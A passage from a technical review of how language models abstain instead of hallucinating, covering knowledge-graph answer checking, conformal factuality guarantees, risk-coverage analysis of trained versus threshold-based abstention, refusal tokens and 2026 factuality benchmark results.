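$$\Delta U = U_{\text{with documents}} - U_{\text{without documents}}$$

The system uses this change, along with the uncertainty without documents, to decide whether the model's own knowledge or the retrieved text can support an answer. It considers refusing only if neither can. With ten irrelevant documents, a plain uncertainty threshold made the untrained model refuse 77% of the questions it knew, and the two-stage rule reduced this to 28%. The share of responses that were either correct answers or justified refusals rose from 44% to 52%. The rule takes extra computation because the system must estimate the model's uncertainty twice per question.

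## Checking an answer against a knowledge graph

In a lookup system such as ConfRAG, the model reads the search results and can still give a wrong answer. A system can instead let the model draft an answer, break the draft into claims, and have a program compare each claim with a knowledge graph before the user sees the answer.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, report that checking answers against a knowledge graph eliminated false answers, but this result follows largely from how they define their measures. They also conclude that training a model to abstain teaches it the wording of abstentions rather than the limits of its knowledge, but their experiment gives little support for this.

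### One rule, three claims

The Licensing Oracle works in five steps:

1. A program retrieves the part of the graph around the entities in the question, following up to three links.
2. The model drafts an answer with those facts in its prompt.
3. A smaller model finds the names in the draft, and the program turns each claim into a triple.
4. The program looks for each triple in the graph. If any is missing, the system answers "I don't know".
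5. The program tests the triples against a set of constraints, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth. If any triple fails, the system again answers "I don't know".

The user sees the draft only if every claim passes. The graph might give the Colorado River's length as 2,334 km but leave out the Dolores River, one of its tributaries.

| Draft | True? | Triple in graph? | What the user sees |
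|---|---|---|---|
| The Colorado River is 2,334 km long | Yes | Yes | The draft |
| The Colorado River is 1,800 km long | No | No | "I don't know" |
| The Dolores River is a tributary of the Colorado | Yes | No | "I don't know" |

The rule treats a false claim and an unrecorded one the same way. One unrecorded claim also suppresses the whole draft, even if the graph supports the other nine.

### Results of the Licensing Oracle

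Ackermann and Emanuilov took data on 9,538 US rivers from DBpedia, built a graph of 118,047 triples and generated 17,726 questions with answers. They fine-tuned one version of Gemma 3 4B on the true answers. For a second version, they followed R-Tuning and replaced the true answer with "I don't know" on the questions Gemma got wrong.

| System | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4,208 | 42.0% |
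| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma, trained on true answers | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma, trained to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Gemini with retrieved text | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Licensing Oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

Each row comes from a single run, without significance tests. The systems answered different numbers of questions, and one answered more than the dataset contains, which the paper doesn't explain.

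All the Oracle's abstentions were appropriate, it gave no false answers to questions that the graph couldn't answer, and every answer it let through was correct. It did equally well on 595 questions about which philosophers influenced one another, getting 89.0% correct.

If the Oracle gave no wrong answers, the 10.9% of questions it didn't answer correctly must have been abstentions. Gemini with retrieved text had no such check, so the 10.5% it didn't answer correctly were presumably errors. At face value, the Oracle gave 0.4 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than Gemini and 10.5 fewer wrong ones, or about 0.04 correct answers lost per error avoided. No other method described so far comes close to this ratio on short factual questions.

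But the paper defines an appropriate abstention as one where the graph doesn't support the claim, which is also when the Oracle abstains, so the Oracle could hardly score less than 100%. The questions and their correct answers also came from the same data as the graph, so the test couldn't reveal errors in the graph. Such errors are likely, because a language model had filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes. If the model invented a river's length, the Oracle would accept that length and the grader would mark it correct.

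The Oracle did badly on one measure, rejecting only 50% of the claims that broke a constraint, although the published procedure should reject all of them. The number of constraints is also unclear. The paper describes seven, but the s-emanuilov page on Hugging Face, where the researchers published the graph, lists 15.

Checking an answer against a knowledge graph adds little when the question is about a single fact. A draft answer passes only if the graph contains it, and then a program could have returned the stored value without a language model. Checking is more useful for longer answers, where the model selects what to include.

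### Does trained abstention learn only wording?

After Gemma was trained to abstain, its abstention precision (the share of its abstentions that were appropriate) was 56.7%. Ackermann and Emanuilov call this barely better than chance and infer that the model had learned linguistic patterns instead of the limits of its knowledge. Their interpretation has several problems.

A model that abstained at random would have a precision equal to the share of questions that call for abstention, not 50%. The paper doesn't report that share.

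The measure also seems to depend on what the graph contains rather than on what the model knew. Gemma abstained on 63.7% of the questions where it should have. Given the 56.7%, this is possible only if it should have answered at least about a third of all the questions, yet untrained Gemma got only a sixth of its questions right. The paper's definition would explain the gap. It counts an abstention as inappropriate whenever the graph contains the answer, even if the model doesn't know it, and a model without access to the graph can't be expected to meet that standard.

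Something also seems to have gone wrong in the training or the grading. The researchers say they trained the factual version on the entire dataset, so they apparently tested it on its own training questions, yet it got only 8.5% right. Every Gemma version scored below the 20% they give for guessing among five options. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can do harm, but it doesn't usually leave a model unable to answer the questions it trained on. The drop from 16.7% may also partly reflect the change in questions.

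The version trained to abstain did well compared with the factual version. The two answered nearly the same number of questions correctly, 1,499 and 1,527. If the factual version attempted every question, then on balance all the other version's abstentions replaced wrong answers.

In *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), the researchers generalized their view and disputed Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, always has to produce some text, and its probabilities reflect how common a pattern was in training, not whether a statement is true. The paper argues that an abstention is therefore just another pattern of text that certain contexts trigger, and that no reward can give the model a sense of what it doesn't know.

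Even if nearly all of this is true, a learned pattern is still useful for abstaining if its triggers tend to accompany errors, and rare or inconsistent patterns do. R-Tuning lost fewer correct answers per error avoided than random withholding, even on kinds of fact absent from its training. Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's abstention rate by altering its activations while keeping the wording of the questions the same.

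Other results partly support the sceptics. The dampener made the version of ConfQA trained on multiple-choice questions refuse most DBpedia questions, and irrelevant documents had a similar effect on Zhou and colleagues' R-Tuning model. So trained abstention depends on wording more than a developer would like, but also on something related to knowledge.

### What a missing fact means

The closed-world assumption treats anything absent from a graph as false. Under the open-world assumption, something absent may be true or false. *When Verification Fails* (2026) gives a checking rule for each assumption. A closed-world checker accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it, while an open-world checker rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it.

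An open-world checker would accept the claim about the Dolores River, and it would reject the length of 1,800 km if it had a rule that a river has only one length. But it would also accept an invented tributary, because a list of known tributaries doesn't contradict a new one. The Licensing Oracle's rule rejects the invented tributary, but it also rejects true claims that are missing from the graph.

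*LLMpedia* (2026) lets the language model that checks claims answer "insufficient" as well as "supported" or "refuted", so it isn't forced to choose between the last two. The model is instructed never to count missing evidence as refutation, because a naive checker does so and overstates the number of false claims. Researchers have long made the same mistake. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal fact-checking, notes that they routinely take a low score from methods that search a graph for supporting paths as a sign that a claim is false.

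The cost of gaps is easy to estimate. Let C and W be a model's correct and wrong answers, and let g be the share of the correct ones that the graph contains. If the graph contains none of the wrong ones, strict checking loses

$$\frac{C(1-g)}{W}$$

correct answers for each error avoided. For a model with 72 correct and 18 wrong answers, this is 0.2 if the graph contains 95% of the correct ones and 1.2 if it contains 70%. With an empty graph it is 4, the same as withholding answers at random.

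Developers can try to fill gaps in the graph. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a checker that searches the open web when the graph doesn't have enough evidence. In *Leveraging LLM-GNN Integration for Open-World Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, Abdallah, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026) present GLOW, a system in which a neural network predicts likely answers from the graph's structure and a language model chooses among them. They report that GLOW improved on earlier systems by an average of 38%. But a predicted link is a guess, so a system that uses one loses the certainty that made the graph attractive.

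Another option is to accept a missing link only if some text supports it. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) tested whether such support shows that a link is correct. They deleted facts from a graph at random, so they knew the right answers, and ran two systems on 300 questions each from ComplexWebQuestions and WebQSP. GoG fills gaps from the model's memory and accepts everything the model produces. Their own system, TGComplete, takes candidates from Wikipedia and rejects those without enough support. These are the results with 40% of the facts deleted.

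| Questions | System | Links accepted | Accepted links that match a deleted fact | Rejected links that were correct | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexWebQuestions | GoG | 507 | 2.6% | – | 39.3% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | TGComplete | 158 | 15.2% | 24.4% | 38.3% |
| WebQSP | GoG | 370 | 13.5% | – | 64.0% |
| WebQSP | TGComplete | 257 | 21.4% | 50.2% | 68.3% |

Neither difference in correct answers is statistically significant. Across the deletion tests, 76–96% of the correct links had no supporting passage, even when the researchers searched all 6,040 articles in their collection. These percentages would probably have been lower if the researchers had let a checker combine several passages or search the wider web.

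Kang and colleagues treat text support as a noisy but positive sign of correctness, because the links TGComplete accepted were more often right. But in their data, text supported the same share of GoG's correct and incorrect links on ComplexWebQuestions, 4% of each. TGComplete's advantage may therefore come from finding better candidates rather than from checking them.

The systems lost few answers when so many correct links were rejected, because they seldom needed those links. They often reached the answer by another route through the graph, and on ComplexWebQuestions about 30% of the correct answers came directly from the model's memory. A missing link does more harm when it contains the answer, as with most questions about single facts.

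### Extraction errors and stale records

The check can fail even with a complete graph if the program turns a claim into the wrong triple. Ackermann and Emanuilov assumed perfect extraction in their evaluation. They acknowledge that extraction errors could block true claims, or let false ones through if the wrong triple happens to be in the graph.

Exact matching makes this worse. In the paper's example, the extractor gives the Colorado's length in metres as 2334000 and the graph stores 2334000.0, so a strict text comparison would find no match. A sensible answer rounded to 2,330 km would fail too. The researchers also mention the difference between "has mouth" and "flows into", and questions that don't specify which Colorado River they mean.

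Some claims don't fit into a triple. "The river was too shallow for steamboats in most summers" involves a cause, a period and an exception. A program might drop the claim, which leaves it unchecked, or reduce it to a simpler one that the graph happens to support. The Oracle also checks triples one at a time, so it can't verify a conclusion that follows only from several facts together.

A language model used as the checker handles wording better but makes its own errors. *When Verification Fails* found that models of various families and sizes accepted too many claims whose parts couldn't all be true, apparently because they checked only the most salient part.

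Records also go out of date. If a company has moved from Nepal to India and the graph still lists Nepal, a strict checker blocks the correct answer and accepts the old one. Training the model further wouldn't help, and the user would see the error with a source attached.

### Constrained generation and revision

A system can also use the graph to restrict what the model writes, instead of checking a finished draft. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) stores the graph's paths in a prefix tree, a structure that lists every permitted continuation of what the model has written so far. After "Colorado River, tributary", the model can choose only tokens that begin the name of a recorded tributary. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) applies the restriction only while the model is writing a triple. The model writes freely between triples, so it can still draw a false conclusion from true facts.

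These methods guarantee that a path exists in the graph, but not that it answers the question. If a user asks which tributary joins the Colorado near a certain town and the graph lacks it, the model has to name another tributary unless the developer also lets it abstain. Strict checking would at least produce "I don't know".

A system that stays close to the graph can also fail to use what the model knows. In Think-on-Graph, a model explores the graph one link at a time. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, this system answered 20.7% of WebQSP questions with 40% of the graph's facts deleted, while the same model answered 39.7% without any graph. Missing facts may not be the main reason, since Think-on-Graph did no better with only 20% deleted.

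Revision keeps the draft and changes the parts that conflict with the record. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes KGR, a system that extracts the claims from a draft, selects the relevant facts, checks the claims against them and rewrites the draft. *Knowledge-Aware Self-Correction in Language Models via Structured Memory Graphs* (2025) describes a similar method that uses stored triples and requires no retraining. In *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025), the model builds a small graph while answering, then corrects or extends the graph using retrieved text.

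Revision would change only the false claim of the three about the river, replacing 1,800 km with 2,334 km. The user would get a correct answer instead of an abstention, and the true claim about the Dolores would stay. But an invented tributary would also stay, and if a record were outdated, revision would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Conformal guarantees

Unlike these methods, conformal prediction lets a developer choose an error rate in advance, using questions with known answers. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to language models by making answers less specific until they were likely enough to be true. They report correctness guarantees of 80–90% while keeping most of the original text.

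A common version scores each claim in an answer and deletes those below a threshold τ. For each graded answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims, then sets τ high enough to work for a share 1 − α of those answers. If new questions resemble the graded ones, then

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \geq 1-\alpha$$

An answer with no claims left counts as true, so a system can meet the guarantee by saying nothing, just as it can lower its hallucination rate that way. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this filtering with reference texts rather than graphs. At strict settings, the filter often left answers empty or useless. When they set the threshold on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's claims, accuracy could fall below the guaranteed level. Replacing some true claims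 with plausible false ones had the same effect. Adding enough false claims to the graded answers restored the guarantee, but many more answers were then left empty.

Scoring claims better means fewer are discarded. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) trains the scoring function instead of scoring each claim by how often it recurs in repeated answers, and reports keeping up to 141% more claims with the same guarantee.

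For knowledge graphs, the guarantee usually applies to a set of answers. *Towards Trustworthy Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2024) was an early attempt to combine knowledge graphs with such a guarantee. Its system, UaG, sets a threshold at every link. If it is asked where the director of *Inception* studied and drops Christopher Nolan at the first link, it can't reach his university at the next. Each threshold also affects which paths later thresholds apply to, which breaks the assumption that graded and new questions are interchangeable.

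*Conformal Path Reasoning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring whole paths, with lower scores for better ones. Each graded question gets the score of its best correct path. The threshold is set so that a share 1 − α of these scores are at or below it, and the system returns the answers at the end of every path that scores no higher than the threshold. The table compares their method, CPR, with UaG. Each cell gives the share of answer sets that contained a correct answer, then the average number of answers per set.

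| Guaranteed share | WebQSP, UaG | WebQSP, CPR | ComplexWebQuestions, UaG | ComplexWebQuestions, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72.3% / 98.8 | 76.8% / 17.8 | guarantee missed | 76.6% / 24.0 |
| 50% | 51.8% / 14.3 | 61.4% / 7.1 | guarantee missed | 58.8% / 11.4 |
| 20% | 25.6% / 1.7 | 50.8% / 1.6 | 26.7% / 28.0 | 29.9% / 3.4 |

CPR is clearly better than UaG, but its guarantee is much weaker than a limit on hallucination. It guarantees that at least one answer in the set is correct, but doesn't limit how many of the others are wrong. Some questions have several correct answers, but a user who receives 18 candidates still has to work out which to believe.

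Gaps in the graph also limit what the method can guarantee. When the search finds no path to a correct answer, Lin and colleagues give the question an infinite score. If this happens for more than a share α of the graded questions, the threshold becomes infinite. The system then returns every path it found, but the correct answer is still missing whenever the search couldn't reach it. A 95% guarantee therefore requires a graph and a search that reach a correct answer for at least about 95% of questions. Lin and colleagues did not test guarantees above 70%.

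## The trade-off between errors and answered questions

A system can avoid errors by declining to answer, so researchers look at risk and coverage together. A risk–coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage.

### Risk–coverage curves

Suppose a model answers ten questions and a developer ranks the answers by the model's confidence, highest first. In that order they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong. If the developer sets a high confidence threshold, users see only the first few answers, and lowering it lets them see more.

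| Answers shown | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Wrong answers among them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Risk | 0% | 25% | 17% | 25% | 40% |

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) condenses the curve into one number. With N ranked answers, it is the average

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

where R_k is the risk when the system shows the k most confident answers. In this example it is 0.19, and lower is better. Even a perfect ranking, with all six right answers first, would give 0.11, because at high coverage the system has to show some of the wrong ones.

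If the ranking were random, the risk would average 40% at every level of coverage, so the curve would be flat and the AURC would be 0.40. The hallucination rate, which equals coverage times risk, would still fall as the system showed fewer answers.

With selective answering, a developer can choose any point on the curve by moving the threshold. A model trained to abstain usually gives only one point, because its training determines when it answers. This makes comparison difficult, as Zhang and colleagues illustrate with two hypothetical models. The first attempts 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second attempts 80% and gets 90% right. Over all questions, the first has a much lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%), but the second is far more accurate (72% against 5%). Neither measure shows which is better at abstaining, since the second might also be right 99% of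 the time on its most confident 5%. A fair test sets the threshold so that selective answering has the same coverage as the trained model, then compares their risks.

### What ConfQA gives up

The table below is calculated from Huang and colleagues' reported results. It compares the untrained model without the dampener to ConfQA with the dampener. The break-even penalty is the number of correct answers lost for each wrong answer avoided, so ConfQA scores higher than the untrained model only if the penalty for each wrong answer is greater than this number.

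| Question set | Coverage, before → after | Risk, before → after | Correct answers lost per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided per 100 questions | Break-even penalty | Same, withholding at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 78.0% → 36.7% | 33.3% → 14.2% | 20.5 | 20.8 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| IMDb | 65.8% → 36.7% | 31.9% → 11.4% | 12.3 | 16.8 | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| SimpleQA | 55.9% → 7.0% | 64.2% → 30.0% | 15.1 | 33.8 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
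| CRAG | 84.4% → 43.8% | 30.5% → 10.0% | 19.3 | 21.3 | 0.91 | 2.3 |

On DBpedia, IMDb and CRAG, ConfQA loses less than half as many correct answers per error avoided as random withholding would. On SimpleQA it does only a little better than random withholding. The break-even penalty looks most favourable there because the untrained model was wrong so often that withholding almost any answer helped. Random withholding down to 7% coverage would have cut wrong answers from 35.9 to about 4.5 per 100 questions. ConfQA cut them to 2.1, so most of the drop came from answering less.

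If the penalty for errors is high enough, it is better to answer nothing. On SimpleQA, ConfQA gives 4.9 correct answers for every 2.1 wrong ones, so it scores below zero once the penalty for an error exceeds 2.3 points. The limits are about 6 points on DBpedia, 8 on IMDb and 9 on CRAG.

The trained ConfQA model can also be run without the dampener. On DBpedia, it then loses only 0.35 correct answers per error avoided, relative to the untrained model. Adding the dampener avoids another 12.3 errors per 100 questions but loses another 17.5 correct answers, or 1.4 per error avoided. For DBpedia-like questions, the dampener is therefore worth using only if the penalty for an error is more than 1.4 points, rather than 0.99. Adding the dampener loses 0.9 correct answers per error avoided on IMDb and CRAG, and 0.5 on SimpleQA.

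Huang and colleagues compare ConfQA with prompting, R-Tuning and Idk, but not with selective answering at equal coverage. If training changed none of the model's answers, ConfQA kept 61% of the correct DBpedia answers and 20% of the wrong ones. To do the same on the untrained model, selective answering would need a confidence score with an AUROC of roughly 0.78, assuming that scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The required AUROC is about 0.73 for SimpleQA, 0.84 for CRAG and 0.85 for IMDb. Some estimators reach the lower end of that range without any training, so it is quite possible that a threshold on their scores would have matched ConfQA on DBpedia and SimpleQA.

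### Better answers or better abstentions?

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO. At a fixed coverage, a method can lower risk in only two ways. It can produce fewer wrong answers, which they call answering ability, or it can choose better which answers to withhold, which they call distinguishing ability. They split the risk at coverage c exactly into these parts:

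$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here r₀ is the risk of the original model when it answers everything. G_ans is the number of wrong answers that the method corrects minus the number of right answers that it makes wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong.

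In a hypothetical case, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A developer could put a threshold on its answers or retrain it to abstain, and either system would withhold 40 answers.

| | Threshold | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld questions that the original model got wrong | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Other answers corrected / spoiled | 0 / 0 | 5 / 2 |
| G_dis | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| G_ans | 0 | 3/60 = 0.05 |
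| Wrong answers shown | 10 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Risk | 16.7% | 11.7% |

The retrained model has lower risk only because three more of the 60 answers it gives are right. It does not abstain any better.

The results for TruthRL were very similar. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, all without retrieval, separately on NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. They then set confidence thresholds on the original models so that they answered the same share of questions as the TruthRL models. With mean log-probability as the confidence score, the original models would have got 59% of the withheld questions wrong. With semantic entropy, the figure was 84.6%, almost identical to TruthRL's 84.3%. But TruthRL also improved the models' answers in all nine settings, with an average G_ans of 5.1 points.

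For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL and semantic entropy each answered 72.7% of the questions, with risks of 16.2% and 22.1%. Compared with semantic entropy, TruthRL's better answers lowered its risk by 6.1 points, while its slightly worse choices about which answers to withhold raised it by 0.2 points.

The split is limited because G_dis scores each abstention by the answer the original model would have given. TruthRL gives no answer when it abstains, so we can't see what the retrained model would have answered. The finding is still strong evidence against crediting TruthRL's lower risk to a better sense of when to abstain.

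If better answers explain the advantage, a developer should be able to get it without training the model to abstain. Zhang and colleagues train the model with right-or-wrong rewards, then apply a threshold to its confidence, an approach they call TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". The table gives risk at matched coverage, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. For TAPS, the researchers refitted the probe after the accuracy training.

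| Coverage matched to | That method | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.4% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
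| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

With a probe, TAPS had a mean risk 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Nearly all of that lead comes from Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering. TAPS won all nine comparisons on that model, by an average of 5.1 points. On the other two models it won only eight of 18, and its mean risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons aren't independent, because the three versions of TruthRL behave similarly and TAPS uses the same trained model against all of them. TAPS seems about as good as TruthRL on two of the models and clearly better on Qwen3-8B.

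The results for R-Tuning are more relevant to ConfQA, which also uses supervised fine-tuning. Applying a semantic entropy threshold to the original model, without retraining it, gave a risk more than 5 points lower than R-Tuning's. This makes it doubtful that ConfQA would beat a good threshold. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues used the version of R-Tuning that trains on true answers the model didn't know, and they made four passes through the data. ConfQA avoids both and probably damages the model less.

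Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but it often made Llama's own confidence signals worse at ranking answers, especially on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. The refitted probe was less affected, so a developer who retrains a model should fit the probe again instead of keeping the old one. Overall, accuracy training still lowered risk in 81 of 90 matched comparisons with the original models, by 3.6 points on average.

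TAPS also lets the developer choose the coverage. By contrast, TruthRL's coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the model answered more questions with a reward of +0.5 for abstaining (45.5%) than with −0.5 (38.2%), although a higher reward should encourage it to abstain more. In a further series with Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered almost every question at a reward of −1, where abstaining is no better than an error. Nearly all the drop in coverage came between −1 and −0.9, and raising the reward further had little consistent effect.

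### A trained selector and its limits

A developer can also train the confidence estimator and leave the answering model unchanged. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. A correct answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one lost τ and an abstention earned 0, where τ is the confidence the user requires. This is equivalent to a penalty λ of τ/(1 − τ), so the tested thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 correspond to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7.

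The basic filter prompts the original model to judge whether its answer is true and compares the scores it gives to "True" and "False". The researchers used 500 graded TriviaQA questions to convert this comparison into a probability. The selector uses the same question but adds a small set of extra weights, which the researchers trained on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 questions. Both methods judge the same candidate answers. The researchers also trained the answering model with four variants of reinforcement learning, and the table includes the one that scored best. Each result is an average over the two thresholds, and scores are in points per 100 questions.

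| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | Risk | Score | NQ-Open: coverage | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
| Basic filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |
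| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector gave about 11 more correct answers per 100 questions than the filter, with no more wrong ones. Much of the gain in coverage comes from the 0.85 threshold, where the filter released only two answers out of 2,000 and the selector answered 21% of the questions. The comparison is fairer at 0.65, where both answered roughly 40% of the questions. There the selector's risk was 16.2%, compared with 23.0% for the filter. When the researchers used the same 8,000 graded answers to readjust the filter's score, the results barely changed, so the selector's advantage doesn't come just from having more graded answers to learn from.

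The selector did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a version of NaturalQuestions. Its ranking of answers improved there too, with the AUROC rising from 0.65 to 0.79, but its average score stayed below zero because it was overconfident on the new questions. Only 54% of the answers it released as more than 65% likely to be right were correct, and raising the threshold to 0.85 increased this only to 66%. A developer who needed 65% accuracy could have roughly broken even at the higher threshold, but the system would then have answered only 4% of the questions. Terven and colleagues did not test whether recalibrating on NQ-Open questions would help.

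Grading may explain part of the shortfall. The researchers graded by exact text matching, and when they reviewed 150 responses, they found 40 correct ones that had been marked wrong. After they corrected the grades for only the reviewed responses, the selector's score on NQ-Open was −0.40, with an interval from −1.52 to +0.64, so it may be no worse than abstaining on everything. Its advantage over the filter on TriviaQA remained.

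The study supports fewer conclusions about reinforcement learning. None of the changes the researchers tried made a clear difference, and the results varied a lot between training runs. The comparison with the selector was also uneven, because the answering model trained on only 504 questions and the selector on 2,000. The penalty also had no effect in many training steps. The algorithm compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group, and an answer earns 1 − τ if it is correct and −τ if it is wrong. If all eight responses are answers, every reward contains the same −τ, which cancels out. The model then learns which answers are right, but it learns how heavily errors are penalized only from groups that mix answers with abstentions.

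### The case for training the model itself

Selective answering runs an extra component for every question. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy required ten additional answers per question, and Terven and colleagues' selector runs the 14-billion-parameter model again to judge each answer. The system must also finish an answer before deciding whether to show it. A model trained to abstain answers or says that it is unsure, without a separate check.

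Huang and colleagues argue that ConfQA can work when token-level confidence is unavailable. A company that builds an application on another firm's model often sees only the text, but it can easily detect the words "I am unsure" and start a search. Huang and colleagues also recommend ConfQA for systems that take in speech and respond with speech, where retrieval is often not yet an option.

These advantages are narrower than they seem. Training a model to abstain requires access to its weights, and a developer with that access could instead fit a probe, which adds almost no computation. The system could then print "I am unsure" whenever the probe's score is low, giving outside users the same signal. Training saves the most computation when the alternative is repeated sampling.

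A developer can also combine the two approaches. Zhang and colleagues applied a probe to the answers that Qwen3-8B gave after TruthRL training. On NaturalQuestions and PopQA, the combination sometimes had lower risk than TAPS at low coverage, while TAPS did better near the upper end of their shared coverage range. On TriviaQA the two were about equal. The combination might suit a very cautious application, but adding the probe can only reduce coverage, because it cannot recover an answer once the model has abstained.

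All these tests used short answers without retrieved documents. A threshold on a whole answer suits a biography with one doubtful date poorly, because leaving out the date would serve the user better than withholding the entire biography.

### Controlling how often a model answers

The easiest way to control the trade-off is with an instruction in the prompt, but stating a confidence threshold had little effect in Terven and colleagues' tests. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 78% of 200 TriviaQA questions when told to answer only if it was more than 60% confident, and 75% when the threshold was 95%. Reinforcement learning made it more cautious overall but not much more responsive to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points if the training penalty had matched the stated threshold, and by 2.2 points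 if the penalty had been fixed.

Training can instead let the developer adjust how readily the model refuses. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on ordinary conversations mixed with refusals. They put one special token at the start of every refusal and another at the start of every normal response. The trained model begins its reply by predicting one of these tokens, and the system starts a refusal whenever the probability of the refusal token is above a threshold T. The developer can change T to adjust the trade-off between errors and answered questions without retraining the model.

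Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Lowering T made the model refuse more of both kinds. The trade-off was better when the training data included prompts that resembled the ones to refuse but should be answered. The researchers also trained a version with five refusal tokens, each for a different reason, such as incomplete questions or unsafe requests. A developer could then make the model more willing to answer incomplete questions without making it less careful about unsafe requests.

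A threshold only changes whether the model refuses to answer, not the knowledge stored in it. In one example, a user asks when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, which is by H. G. Wells. The model's answer corrects the mistake when the threshold is low, but when it is high, the answer is that Orwell wrote the book in 1952.

The score also comes before the answer, so it depends on the question alone. That works for requests about events after the training cutoff, but it may work less well for obscure facts, where the model's activations after it writes an answer can reveal more. The refusals in training also depended on the type of question rather than on whether the model being trained knew the answer. Combining the token with labels like ConfQA's would be a natural next step because it would replace the dampener's two settings with a continuous range.

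### Released models in late 2026

Some public benchmarks now count abstentions separately from errors. One is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Its main score is the same as the factuality score but has a different name.

The top scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored just above zero. Soon afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points and only four of 40 models had positive scores. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with 33 points, and by September GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

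In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads this version with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, whether it got them wrong or abstained. A model that gets 90% of questions right and 10% wrong therefore has a rate of 100%. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%. It must have abstained on nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly, and a model that small probably answered very few.

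The table gives approximate coverage and risk for some models, calculated from their published scores. Those scores are rounded, and the calculation counts partial answers as abstentions.

| Model | Benchmark version | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 1 | 57% | 37% | 94% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 1 | 67% | 24% | 91% | 26% |
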